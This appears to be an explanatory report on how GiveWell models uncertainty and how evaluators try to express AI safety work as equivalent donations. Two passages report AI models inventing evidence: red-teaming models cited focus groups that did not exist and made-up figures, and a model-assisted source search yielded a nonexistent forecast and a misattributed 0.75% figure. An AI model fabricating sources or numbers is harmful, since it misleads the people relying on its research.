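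Including uncertainty for only some inputs can also make comparisons unfair. If an evaluator uses ranges only where a trial provides a confidence interval, a charity with a large trial in a different setting from its own could look much more certain than one with a small trial in the setting where it works. The ranges would leave out the guesswork needed to apply the large trial's result elsewhere. Rao calls the method "quite a rough approach" and no longer endorses all of the post's arguments.

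Naguib (2023), in *The Funder's Meta-Problem*, simulated a funder over many rounds of decisions. The funder did much better when it tracked its uncertainty and chose when to re-evaluate programs than when it relied on a single study. This supports Haber's general point, though it doesn't show that the 20th percentile is the right threshold.

### When the model itself is wrong

A simulation varies the numbers in a model but keeps the formulas. Bates found that GiveWell had counted deaths indirectly caused by malaria for Malaria Consortium but had forgotten to count them for the Against Malaria Foundation. Ten thousand runs of that model would have produced a range of estimates for nets, all of which left out the benefit of preventing those deaths.

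GiveWell's internal critics found a similar gap in its estimate for vitamin A. Some children who get vitamin A also get azithromycin, an antibiotic that reduces deaths, so the estimate could count deaths that azithromycin would have prevented anyway. GiveWell thought that ignoring this overlap might overstate vitamin A's cost-effectiveness by about 20%. The critics also thought that the length and complexity of the models had led to at least two errors. The model for nets ran to 225 lines.

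To account for structural errors in its model, GiveWell also asks whether experts are enthusiastic about a program, whether the way it is supposed to work makes sense, and whether the organization has a good track record. It often doesn't convert the answers into units of value. Before settling on this approach, GiveWell spoke to people who make large decisions at investment firms and a global health nonprofit, and none of them would rely entirely on a quantitative model. GiveWell concedes that it has no consistent way to decide how much weight to give these considerations.

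### Reviews of past grants

GiveWell now also reviews grants two or three years later to compare what happened with what it predicted. These reviews, which it calls "lookbacks", can show whether it tends to be too optimistic. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) describes one program that did much better than expected and one that did much worse.

GiveWell had predicted that the first $17 million for New Incentives would avert about 4,000 deaths, and now thinks the number was about 8,000. That lowers the estimated cost per death averted from about $4,250 to about $2,125. The main reason is that enrolling a child cost $20 instead of the expected $40. New Incentives became more efficient as it grew, and dollars bought more as the Nigerian currency fell.

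Cohen recalled that the original estimate was close to the funding bar and that staff debated whether to make the grant. A rule that penalized uncertainty might have blocked it. Rao's adjustment would also have moved New Incentives down the list, although one success, helped by a falling currency, doesn't prove either method wrong.

The worse case was Dispensers for Safe Water, an Evidence Action program that puts chlorine dispensers next to wells and other water sources. GiveWell had expected about half of the people nearby to use them, but only about a sixth did. Evidence Action's own monitoring had not revealed this. GiveWell noticed because it had paid for a separate study in Kenya that happened to cover some of the same areas. Further checks suggested that the people collecting the data had departed from the written instructions, for example in how they chose households, and three or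 four modest biases multiplied together to produce a large one.

These reviews can check costs and the number of people reached, but they provide much less evidence about deaths. GiveWell has no new trial of New Incentives, so both the 4,000 and the 8,000 depend on earlier evidence about how much the payments raise vaccination and how well vaccines work. The reviews can also contain mistakes. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) needed corrections after staff found an error in the New Incentives figures less than two weeks after publication.

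Because of the optimizer's curse, funded programs should do worse than expected on average. The record so far is mixed, and a 2021 grant to Fortify Health, which adds iron to flour in India, turned out to be far more cost-effective than GiveWell had estimated. There are too few reviews to tell whether the prediction holds, especially since the final benefit can't be observed directly in any of them.

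GiveWell also pays for new evidence. Its *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact* reports 18 grants in 2025, worth about $39 million, that aimed mainly to improve later decisions. One paid for a large randomized trial of door-to-door delivery of a diarrhea treatment in Bauchi, Nigeria. A smaller grant, for $408,142, funds the tracking of malaria cases and the condition of nets in another Nigerian state through 2028. GiveWell can use both measurements directly in its net model.

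### Using AI to find mistakes

Between May and September 2025, GiveWell tested whether AI models could criticize its research. According to *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025), staff first had ChatGPT 5 Pro summarize the academic literature on a program. They then gave a model that summary and GiveWell's own reports, and told it to think of 20 to 30 criticisms, discard any that the reports already covered, and keep the 15 that mattered most. Staff did this for six kinds of program, including mosquito nets, malaria vaccines and water chlorination.

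About 15% of the criticisms were useful. One of the best concerned treatment for malnourished children. Programs weigh children when they arrive, which is usually when they are thinnest, so some would gain weight even without treatment. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflates its estimate. The problem lies in how GiveWell measures the effect, so a simulation could not have found it.

Many of the other criticisms were based on misunderstandings of GiveWell's work, and some cited evidence that didn't exist, including focus groups in Kenya and Malawi. The models also made up figures for how much a problem would change cost-effectiveness. They found little new about nets, which GiveWell has studied for years.

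GiveWell still thinks the method is worthwhile for programs it knows less well, since each report takes only about 75 minutes of staff time. By December 2025, it had the impression that about 30% of the criticisms were useful. The models in the main test are now more than a year old, so current models may do better.

### What GiveWell did with its 2023 plans

GiveWell has added the tables it promised, which vary one input at a time. It had also planned to include simulated ranges for final results when it published its revised models of the Top Charities, but it has not yet added them. An anonymous forum post, *Does GiveWell still plan to model the uncertainty*, examined GiveWell's grants up to June 2024 and found no analysis that covered the uncertainty in all the inputs.

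Cohen replied that GiveWell had run into problems with the full simulations and had chosen to publish its updated reports without them. GiveWell still intended to add the ranges, but not to base decisions on them.

GiveWell has made more progress on checking its data. For its $276 million grant for nets in the DRC, it compared several sources on child deaths, and it now reviews past grants regularly. The work on insecticide resistance took longer. In September 2024, nine months after publishing the example of Chad and Nigeria, GiveWell still described its assumptions about resistance as outdated. Its page on a December 2024 grant for nets, published a year after the grant, lists among its reservations unanswered questions about insecticide-treated nets that could change the model, which it calls "significant ITN research debt."

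## What have evaluators of AI safety work borrowed from GiveWell?

People who evaluate AI safety work have tried GiveWell's practices of publishing spreadsheets that readers can change, measuring different projects in one unit, asking what would have happened without the money, and correcting mistakes in public. Anyone can adopt these practices, but GiveWell's evidence is harder to copy.

### Open spreadsheets and public corrections

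In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026), a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, published a calculator that compares a career in AI safety with donations to GiveWell's charities. Hazem listed 22 sources and let readers choose every input from a menu, including the chance of an AI catastrophe and how much the risk falls each time the total amount of safety research doubles. Choosing a 0.38% chance of catastrophe instead of 0.75% halves the estimated value of the career.

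Hazem had attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters. Less than six weeks later, a member of the group replied that its 2022 estimate was 25%, about 33 times as high, and that a January 2026 forecast Hazem cited did not exist. Hazem had used the AI model Claude to find sources and could not say where the 0.75% came from. The post now opens with a correction and a warning that other numbers are probably wrong too.

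When GiveWell checked the old deworming estimate, it could compare the inputs with official counts of disease. Hazem's reader could check what Samotsvety had forecast but not whether the forecast was good.

### What would have happened anyway

GiveWell reduces its estimates when another funder might have paid for the same malaria nets. In a career model, the equivalent question is whether someone just as good would have taken the job. Hazem counts only 30% of a new researcher's work as additional, but describes the figure as a judgment call and doubts that anyone could measure it.

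FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had an AI forecaster estimate the chance that each of 18 AI safety proposals would achieve a chosen outcome by the end of 2028, with and without a donation. An employee of the company published the results in *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, and four of them are below.

| Organization | Result | Donation | Chance without it | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
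| ControlAI | 250 members of parliament in G7 countries outside the US sign its statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognized safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% |
| Timaeus | Two outside safety groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% |
| Tarbell Center | Two government proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% |

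The Tarbell Center is the most likely to succeed, but the donation hardly changes its chances. The forecasts of what would happen without a donation account for other donors stepping in, much as GiveWell accounts for funding from the Global Fund.

The forecaster ran an average of 78 web searches per proposal and did not contact the applicants. By 2029, anyone will be able to check which results happened, but not what would have happened with a different amount of money, so the gap between the last two columns will remain a guess. The results also differ in value, which the forecasts don't measure, so ten more percentage points for AI Safety Camp may be worth more or less than 31 for ControlAI.

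### A price for attention

Comparing such different projects requires a common unit. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025) is the fullest attempt to create one. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, who wrote it, described it as early work on a "GiveWell for AI Safety". Abramovitch is a professional trader and donor, and Chen founded Manifund, a website where charitable projects raise money. They chose YouTube because its output is public and the numbers are easy to collect. Together they had about a quarter of one full-time worker's hours for the project, while GiveWell has 79 researchers.

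Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

Views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message

Dividing the total by the cost gives minutes per dollar. One reader applied the first half of the formula to *Writing Doom*, a short film about superintelligent AI:

- Views: 507,000
- Minutes watched per view: one-third of 27, or 9
- Total: about 4.6 million minutes
- Cost: $20,000, the size of a prize the film won
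- Viewer minutes per dollar: 228

The last three factors in the formula adjust for quality. The audience factor is 1 for a random person in the world and higher for people with more influence or more relevant skills. An audience of only the US president might score as much as a billion. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys something important, and the average video by Robert Miles, a longtime AI safety YouTuber, is set at 1. The message factor runs from −1 to 1 and depends on the evaluator's values. If an evaluator most wants viewers to take up AI safety careers and cares half as much about a pause in AI development, a video calling for a pause gets 0.5.

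Abramovitch set the factors by watching a lot of videos and asking about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they followed. Everyone named Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of him, so Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a 12. Abramovitch met most of the 50 at Mox, a community space in San Francisco, or at a weekly social event, so they probably knew far more about AI safety than the average viewer. Abramovitch also justified a high score by pointing out that the average American's income is about seven times the world average.

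Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos, got an overall quality score of 0.1 for short TikTok clips. Miles got 12, so one minute of Miles's videos counted as much as two hours of Trazzi's clips.

### Results and disputed data

Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. They compared this with paying people the average world wage to watch (10 minutes per dollar), YouTube advertising (8) and a Super Bowl advertisement (24 after an adjustment for its American audience). The gap comes partly from the units, because the figures for paid viewing and YouTube advertising are not adjusted for quality.

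AI Species and Cognitive Revolution came out on top. Rational Animations, which had spent the most, came eighth. Michael Dickens, a commenter on the forum, used the same spreadsheet to calculate simple views per dollar:

| Channel | Cost in the study | Views per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi (TikTok) | $24,000 | 217 |
| AI in Context | $126,000 | 36 |
| AI Species | $200,000 | 35 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | $500,000 | 35 |
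| Cognitive Revolution | $750,000, less $500,000 in revenue | 23 |
| Robert Miles | $1 million | 7 |
| Rational Animations | $4.4 million | 5 |

On this measure, the short clips win easily. Whether short or long videos look better depends mostly on the choice of unit.

Several of the inputs were also wrong or disputed. Trazzi said the minutes for the TikTok clips were too low by a factor of ten and the cost should be $8,000, which would raise the clips' score from 18 per dollar to 389. Abramovitch insisted on counting unpaid time, which made the cost $26,000. With Trazzi's minutes, the score would still be about 120. Trazzi also noticed that the podcast's 17 million views belonged to the institute's whole channel, and that the podcast itself had about 1 million. At the same cost, it would get 2 views per dollar instead of 35.

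Miles reported receiving only about $300,000 in grants and said the study left out popular videos made for another channel, Computerphile. Miles calculated that these corrections would make the videos 12.5 to 14.8 times as cost-effective as the study found. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include ten years of Miles's time. If so, the videos would still be up to 4.5 times as cost-effective as the study found.

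For Cognitive Revolution, Abramovitch subtracted advertising and sponsorship revenue from the cost, which tripled the channel's score. If revenue had covered the whole cost, the formula would have divided by zero. Abramovitch admitted that the channel "somewhat breaks my formulas". A channel that can cover its own costs may not need donations, and GiveWell would treat that as a reason to expect less from a grant.

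Trazzi complained that Abramovitch had refused an offer to help and delay publication. Chen said that waiting for everyone's feedback would take too long, and that they preferred to publish often and make corrections in public. People with better data did quickly come forward, but the errors were large enough to change the ranking, and anyone who read the post on its first day saw the wrong ranking.

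### Minutes watched and risk reduced

The commenter lilly objected that viewer minutes are like "number of bednets distributed" rather than cases of malaria averted. Unlike a year of healthy life, which is valuable in itself, a minute of video matters only if it leads to something else, such as a donation or a career change. GiveWell also counts nets, but it has trials that show how much malaria they prevent, while Abramovitch and Chen have no comparable evidence for videos.

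Another commenter, Lucia, suggested also tracking whether viewers go on to share what they watched, change their attitudes and act. Some of this can be measured. Trazzi pointed to a video by the channel Siliconversations that urged viewers to email their representatives and led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views. The Existential Risk Observatory surveys people after they see its articles or videos, and reported that an average of 22% changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk and did not change back. These measures are closer to what matters, but neither shows how much an email or a changed mind reduces the risk.

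Abramovitch agreed that minutes watched are an imperfect measure of engagement and said the study should not cause large shifts in funding. But he defended the measure against Dickens's suggestion that value might rise with the logarithm of time, so that going from 10 minutes to 100 would add only as much as going from 1 to 10. Abramovitch asked when anyone had ever acted because of a video shorter than a minute, and said that people often need one to three years of engagement before they change careers. Matt Brooks, another commenter, replied that hardly anyone acts because of a single long video either. He thought short videos introduce millions of people to the subject and lead YouTube or TikTok to show them more of it.

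GiveWell estimates what the next grant will do, which is what a donor needs to know, while Abramovitch and Chen measured the average return on past spending, as they acknowledged. The score for AI in Context came almost entirely from one very successful video. Chana Messinger, a member of its team, expected the next video to do worse, as the optimizer's curse would predict. That video cost 39 cents per hour watched, compared with 11 cents for the successful one.

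Mox advertised a fellowship for 20 new video creators with the claim that each dollar spent on AI safety videos buys about 120 viewer minutes. That figure is an average of established channels and leaves out those that failed, so new creators will probably do worse.

### Years of research as a unit

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that runs training and research programs, commissioned a model with a different unit, the quality-adjusted research year. This is a year of work by a research scientist of average ability on adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems harder to fool with deliberately misleading inputs. Work by students counts for less, and work by more talented people or on more relevant topics counts for more. The benefit of a program is the expected number of these years with the program minus the expected number without it.

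The center considered measuring reductions in catastrophic risk directly, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), but decided against it because this would have required strong assumptions about how research reduces risk. Research years are easier to estimate from data, such as how many students go on to work in the field. But counting research years gives no value to work by politicians, lobbyists or military leaders.

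The results ranged from 4.7 research years per $1 million for the Atlas Fellowship, a program for high school students, to 29,000 for a social event at a machine learning conference. The event cost $5,200 and supposedly produced 150 years of research, or about $35 per year of research. The center presents its models as a starting point for discussion, but a figure like this still needs the kind of check GiveWell applied to deworming's effect on income.

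An assumption about timing can change the value of students relative to working researchers by a factor of about 26. The center values research 20% less for each year it has to wait, so one research year today is worth six that start in eight years, when today's students might have finished their doctorates. If research instead becomes 20% more valuable each year, one research year today is worth only 0.23 of one that starts in eight years.

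### Why nobody had built an AI safety GiveWell

A week before the YouTube study appeared, commenters on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* discussed why no such evaluator existed. Dickens gave the leading answer, which was that people would disagree about invented inputs. This soon happened in the argument over YouTube, where Trazzi rated the quality of the TikTok clips at 1.0, ten times Abramovitch's score, although both had seen the videos and used the same three factors.

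Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and before that at GiveWell, said that cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety work would go out of date too quickly. A line of research can come in and out of fashion within a few years, and an organization that works with one political party may lose most of its value after an election. She said that one trial GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication, while ChatGPT was less than three years old at the time of her comments.

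Zabel also thought that few small and medium-sized donors would act on the estimates. Chen added that large funders had little reason to publish their own estimates, since they would get their money either way and publishing could only expose them to criticism. AI safety is a small field where people rely on word of mouth, and few want to criticize their colleagues in public.

Some private estimates do exist. An employee of Longview Philanthropy, which advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, said in the same discussion that it uses cost-effectiveness estimates. Other donors mostly can't see this reasoning. Nottingham had found earlier in 2025 that Longview featured only three AI grants publicly, and that the director of one organization Open Philanthropy had turned down claimed not to know Open Philanthropy's criteria. Donors may therefore assume that any project the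 big funders haven't funded is weak, though it may never have applied. After about 20 hours, Nottingham had a list of six organizations seeking donations for work on the safety of superintelligent systems, but was unsure how to rank them.

Dickens still wanted to see more rough estimates, and linked to one as an example. It compared conventional animal advocacy with AnimalHarmBench, a test of how AI models treat animal welfare, as ways to improve the values of future AI. Within about two hours, someone with knowledge of the project replied that the benchmark had cost about $30,000, a tenth of what Dickens had assumed. Dickens's other inputs were still guesses, but publishing the estimate let a reader correct an error that might have lasted for years in a private spreadsheet.

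Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, proposed addressing the deeper disagreements with a separate estimate for each of a few common worldviews. The Center for AI Safety had already done something like this for one question, by plotting the value of its programs under different assumptions about whether research is worth more now or later. Separate estimates let readers find the one that fits their beliefs. But they don't help a donor who is unsure which worldview is right, and evaluators still have to estimate the effect of the money within each worldview.

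### What has appeared since

Abramovitch planned to extend the YouTube study to podcasts, books and articles, and eventually to compare training programs, policy work and research. In April 2026, Chen said that Manifund had published no more studies of this kind and had none in progress. Manifund had already tried to automate part of the work. *Announcing Manival* (Nottingham, 2025) described a tool that uses a language model to score grant proposals on criteria such as the leaders' expertise. The team wanted to see whether the tool could match their judgment.

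grantmaking.ai is a new public database of AI safety organizations and researchers looking for money. Brooks (2026), in *We're building grantmaking.ai*, called it "Crunchbase meets GiveWell" (Crunchbase is a database of startup companies). Organizations can report how long their money will last and what they need, and experienced reviewers can publish their favorites and explain their choices.

Brooks expects billions of dollars in new funding, partly from employees of AI companies whose shares have become valuable. If many of these employees give independently, Zabel's point about a lack of donors will no longer hold. The large funders still have little reason to publish.

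In June 2026, the site opened a $1 million round with grants of $5,000 to $50,000 and Abramovitch as one of three reviewers. In *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, Brooks (2026) said that most of each application would be public and that $100,000 would go to the best commenters to give away. One reader worried that reviewers would follow the first few comments or favor well-known names. Brooks replied that the team had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but had decided against it for this round.

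So far, grantmaking.ai has borrowed more of GiveWell's openness than its calculations. Neither announcement includes a common unit or an estimate of good done per dollar, and donors can't tell from a reviewer's endorsement how much better one project is than another. Grantees must post a short public update every quarter, which should let outsiders compare what grantees promised with what they delivered.

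## How is AI safety work expressed as an equivalent donation to GiveWell?

The conversion multiplies the expected number of deaths averted by GiveWell's cost per life saved. Written out in full, the formula is:

People at stake × chance of catastrophe × share of that chance removed × chance the work would not have happened anyway × GiveWell's cost per life saved

Only the product of the second and third inputs affects the result. Removing 1% of a 1% risk and removing 0.04% of a 25% risk both lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. The fourth input serves the same purpose as GiveWell's discount for funging. The formula assumes that a catastrophe kills everyone at stake, so if it would kill only a tenth of them, the result is a tenth as large.

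### What one basis point is worth

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. If GiveWell can save a life for $5,000, lowering the risk of extinction by one basis point is worth:

- Expected lives saved: 8.2 billion × 0.0001 = 820,000
- Equivalent donation: 820,000 × $5,000 = $4.1 billion

AI safety work therefore breaks even with bednets if it costs $4.1 billion per basis point reduction in extinction risk. A $1 million donation to GiveWell saves about 200 people, so a $1 million AI project has to lower the risk of extinction by 200 in 8.2 billion, or one in 41 million, to do as well. If there is a 70% chance that the project would have happened anyway, it needs to be about three times as effective.

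The table varies the cost per life and the number of people. The first and third rows use the lowest and highest averages for GiveWell's Top Charities, and the last row uses a figure that includes future generations.

| People at stake | Cost per life saved | Value of one basis point | Break-even for a $1 million project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2 billion | $3,500 | $2.9 billion | 1 in 29 million |
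| 8.2 billion | $5,000 | $4.1 billion | 1 in 41 million |
| 8.2 billion | $5,500 | $4.5 billion | 1 in 45 million |
| 8.2 billion | $10,000 | $8.2 billion | 1 in 82 million |
| 90 billion | $5,000 | $45 billion | 1 in 450 million |

AI safety looks better when bednets get more expensive, even though nothing about the AI work has changed.

The $5,000 is a reasonable round number. GiveWell (2026) directed roughly that much per expected life saved in its 2025 metrics year, although some of the money went to programs that mainly do something other than save lives. Individual grants can be further from $5,000. In March 2024, GiveWell funded malaria medicine at about $3,500 per life saved in Borno, Nigeria, and about $6,500 in Togo.

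Donors may not be able to spend $4.1 billion saving lives at that price. From 2009 to 2024, GiveWell directed about $1.45 billion to its current Top Charities, which it expects to save about 340,000 lives. The equivalent of one basis point is nearly three times that amount. GiveWell funds the best opportunities first, so it expects its grants to become less cost-effective, perhaps quickly if donations grow fast. In its hypothetical example, the first $1 million for nets saves lives at $5,000 each, but the next $2 million goes to places with less malaria, where saving a life costs $8,000. At $8,000 per life, the donation equivalent to one basis point would be $6.6 billion.

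AI may itself raise the price. IHP's *The new global health philanthropists are in a hurry to do good* (2026) predicts that billions of dollars in AI wealth will create a new generation of donors. Reid also expects much more philanthropic money for the kinds of programs GiveWell recommends, and cites this as a reason for Coefficient Giving to spend faster, partly to create opportunities for later donors to fund.

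Using only the cost per life also ignores the other benefits of GiveWell's programs. In Ituri, preventing deaths makes up only about half of the modeled benefits of nets. Converting deaths into GiveWell's units of value avoids this problem. If an average person's death counts for 100 units, then 820,000 deaths count for 82 million. Money spent at GiveWell's current 6x bar buys about 0.020 units per dollar, so the equivalent donation is again $4.1 billion. Compared with nets in Ituri, at 16x, it is only $1.5 billion. A modeler has to decide whether "a donation to GiveWell" means its best grants or the last ones it would fund.

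### Hazem's calculator, step by step

Hazem's calculator, published in April 2026, applies the formula to a student who graduates in 2029 and goes into AI safety research. It estimates that this career is worth as much as donating $5.1 million a year to GiveWell. The post lists most of its inputs, so readers can follow the calculation and see where it goes wrong.

Hazem assumed that the career would end around 2033 with the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and that afterwards either AI would solve the remaining problems or everyone would die. This gives the graduate 3.6 working years. New researchers produce less than experienced ones, so the calculator counts these as 1.7 years of average research, out of about 15,000 for the whole field.

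The calculator also assumes that each doubling of the field's total research lowers the risk of catastrophe by 5%. One person adds only a tiny fraction of a doubling. Here is the calculation by hand:

- Doublings added: log₂(1 + 1.7 ÷ 15,000), or 0.00016
- Share of the risk removed: 5% of that, or about 8 in a million
- Fall in the chance of catastrophe, from 0.75%: about 1 in 16 million
- After counting only 30% of the work as additional: about 1 in 54 million
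- Expected lives saved, out of 90 billion: about 1,700
- Equivalent donation at $4,000 per life: $6.6 million

Hazem's total is $13.6 million, about twice as much, and the inputs in the post don't account for the difference. To turn the total into a yearly figure, Hazem assumed that AI would reduce the value of a donation to GiveWell to 74% of its face value. That raises the matching donation to $18.4 million, or $5.1 million a year over the 3.6 years.

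At least one of the post's other results also looks wrong. Hazem wrote that if each doubling of research lowered the risk by 3% instead of 5%, the answer would fall to $1 million a year. In a model that multiplies its inputs, the answer should fall to about $3 million. Hazem also wondered whether the whole field lowers the risk by 0.03 or 3 percentage points, but the field can't remove 3 points from a risk of 0.75%.

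### Who counts among the 90 billion

Most of the 90 billion people do not exist yet. Hazem assumed 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity. On average, humanity would then last about 50 more generations, or 165 billion births. Hazem halved this because an AI catastrophe might not be permanent. Adding the people alive now gives about 90 billion.

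Michael Dickens, who also commented on the YouTube study, called this a clever way to give future people some value without the enormous totals that usually result. The total still depends heavily on the 2% risk per generation. At 0.2%, humanity would last ten times as long on average, and the number of people at stake would rise to more than 800 billion.

The next table scales Hazem's published answer to 8.2 billion people and raises the risk from 0.75% to 25%. Hazem mistakenly attributed the lower figure to the Samotsvety forecasters, who had estimated 25%.

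| Chance of catastrophe | 90 billion people | 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | $2.6 million a year | $240,000 a year |
| 0.75% | $5.1 million a year | $460,000 a year |
| 25% | $170 million a year | $15 million a year |

According to the original post, even at 0.38%, more than 99% of American adults couldn't earn enough to match the career by donating. This is much less certain if only people alive today count. At 0.75%, the matching donation is $460,000 a year, or about $230,000 if calculated by hand. That is a lot of money, but some people in finance or technology give that much.

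The 25% estimate has the opposite effect, making the career look about 33 times as valuable. The Samotsvety member who found the mistake thought most of the other default inputs looked reasonable, and had independently reached an estimate close to the corrected spreadsheet's. On that view, the original numbers are still a cautious lower estimate. Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what skeptical assumptions about AI risk imply, and recommends that users of the calculator enter their own numbers.

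The unit also confused at least one reader, Stephen McAleese, who had assumed that a researcher earning $50,000 did about as much good as a $50,000 donation. He took the post as evidence that doing AI safety research was better than funding it. Another commenter pointed out that the $5.1 million was in donations to GiveWell, not to AI safety. If the model is right, a donor could do as much good by giving far less to AI safety work. Dickens thought a comparison with other ways of protecting the long-term future would be more useful. Hazem had chosen GiveWell to reach people who believe in global health but doubt that AI is dangerous.

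### Research that raises the risk

Dickens thought the biggest omission in Hazem's model was the possibility that safety research does harm. Dickens believes much past research was harmful because it made AI easier to turn into products, which sped up its development. Work on today's models might also draw people away from the harder problem of making much more capable systems safe.

The formula also gives a negative value to projects that raise the risk of extinction. Raising the risk by one basis point causes 820,000 deaths in expectation, which would take $4.1 billion in donations to GiveWell to offset. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned about AI for many years, argued in the comments that the size of the impact is the easy part and that "having the sign end up positive" is hard. In his view, even worthless research does harm because it distracts people.

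Hazem suggested correcting for the chance that research raises the risk. Suppose there is a 90% chance that doubling research lowers the risk by 10%, and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The average is an 8% reduction, so the career keeps four-fifths of its value. At even odds its expected value would be zero, and at worse odds it would be negative, so the graduate should do something else.

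Mo Putera, another commenter, pointed to a model by Rethink Priorities, a research organization that compares charitable causes. Under the model's default assumptions, a small AI safety project had a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and any effect had a 70% chance of being good. This meant about a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of doing harm. If the harm were as large as the help, it would cancel more than 40% of the expected benefit.

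The sign of an AI safety fund's score can also depend on how much an evaluator trusts very favorable outcomes. In one example in Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works*, the fund's score turns negative when the model gives little or no weight to the top 2.5% of simulated results, while GiveWell's score falls by about 1%.

Dickens was unsure about Hazem's correction and thought another input mattered less than an explanation. Dickens wrote that people shouldn't start a career in AI safety unless they can say why earlier work did harm and how they will avoid repeating it.

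### What a bednet is worth if AI arrives soon

Bednets also lose value if the children they save die in a catastrophe a few years later, or if AI would soon have ended malaria anyway. Hazem's calculator allows for this with three scenarios:

| Scenario | Chance | Value a donation keeps | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives and goes well | 28.5% | 10% | 2.9% |
| AGI causes a catastrophe | 0.2% | 3% | Less than 0.1% |
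| No AGI yet | 71.3% | 100% | 71.3% |
| Total | 100% | | 74% |

In the first scenario, AI ends poverty and malaria within a few years, so the donation was mostly unnecessary. Hazem made up the 10% to allow for some delay. In the second, a child saved at age two dies at about four and loses nearly all of the 58 years the donation would have added. Dividing by the 74% raises the effective cost of saving a life from $4,000 to about $5,400. The same adjustment to the break-even point for people alive today would raise the value of one basis point from $4.1 billion to $5.5 billion.

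In this model, when AGI arrives matters much more than whether it goes well. Raising the chance of catastrophe from 0.75% to 25% would hardly change the 74%. The chance of the second scenario would rise from 0.2% to about 7%, but the added probability would come from the first scenario, where the donation is already worth very little.

The 74% applies to a donation in the middle of the graduate's career, around 2031. Hazem's totals imply about 80% for a donation made at graduation in 2029. A donation made today should keep even more of its value, because a net prevents deaths over its first two or three years, before technology that arrives in 2033 could prevent them.

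The child might even benefit from AI. A commenter on *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, a 2022 forum post, pointed out that saving a life could be worth more if AI later gives people better or longer lives. (TAI is transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) Another commenter raised the possibility of technology that greatly extends life. People saved by AI safety work would benefit too, so longer lives would not necessarily favor either side of the comparison.

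The risk of a catastrophe reduces the value of saving a child's life, but by no more than the probability of the catastrophe. Suppose there is a 25% chance of human extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years. A child with 60 years left to live would lose about 11% of those years on average. If all of that risk fell within the next ten years, the loss would be more than 20%. So a person could be quite worried about AI and still think bed nets keep most of their value.

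### Rethink Priorities' discounts and multipliers

Rethink Priorities runs a fund that divides donations among global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. Its model must compare GiveWell's grants with AI safety grants, so it needs an assumption about how AI affects the value of everything else.

When Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the fund in May, it used what it called an AI-risk discount. Someone who gave a 10% weight to an AI catastrophe in the near future would cut the score of every fund that did not work on AI risk by 10%. In the organization's example, GiveWell's score falls from 20,024 to about 18,000. Applying the discount this way means assuming that a catastrophe would eliminate the whole benefit of a donation, which is roughly right for saving young children if the catastrophe comes soon.

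The method has since changed, and Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* now describes a separate multiplier for each fund. A multiplier of 0.8 means AI will probably make the fund 20% less cost-effective, and a multiplier above 1 means AI will probably make it more cost-effective, for example by speeding up research. The model handles the risk of extinction separately. For its own fund, Rethink Priorities uses one estimate of AI's effect for each recipient, whatever moral views it is considering. It warns that AI may change the value of these causes in ways nobody can predict.

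A multiplier for each fund makes more sense than a single discount, since AI could end the need for one program without affecting another. Handling extinction separately also fixes a problem with timing. Rethink Priorities divides each fund's benefits into time periods and places about 90% of the benefit from the lives GiveWell saves in the first five years. This is apparently because the model counts a child's whole remaining life when the donation saves the child, even though most of those years come much later. A donor who gave less weight to later periods because of AI would therefore barely reduce GiveWell's score, even if the donor expected the child to die in 2035.

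AI also affects when to give. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* says AI could plausibly become transformative within a decade, which could bring large investment returns and new things to fund. Donors who don't mind risk might therefore save much of their money, but markets can crash, donors can lose interest, and governments might seize the gains. The FAQ's rule of thumb is to give at least 2% to 8% in total before transformative AI, and more for people who worry about AI safety or expect AI to take longer. In Hazem's model, waiting makes donations to GiveWell worth less, so matching the same career takes $16.9 million at graduation but $18.4 million mid-career.

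### What GiveWell assumes about the future

GiveWell's nearest equivalent to an AI discount is part of the 4% a year by which it reduces the value of future income. GiveWell (2020) builds the 4% from three parts:

- 1.7% because people will be richer, so a given percentage gain will matter less
- 1.4% for the chance that a catastrophe, political instability or a major change in the economy wipes out the benefit
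- 0.9% because early income also brings benefits, such as better nutrition, that build up over time

James Snowden, the researcher who recommended these numbers, chose the 1.4% by judgment. That rate implies about a 13% chance that something will wipe out the benefit within ten years. A colleague, Caitlin McGugan, preferred a total of 6% but found 4% reasonable. *SoGive review of GiveWell's discount rates* (Joshi, 2022) quotes an older GiveWell note, from 2018, which put the chance of a radical change that would cancel the effects of deworming at about 0.5% a year. The note's examples of such changes included human extinction and "radically different labor markets", but not AI by name.

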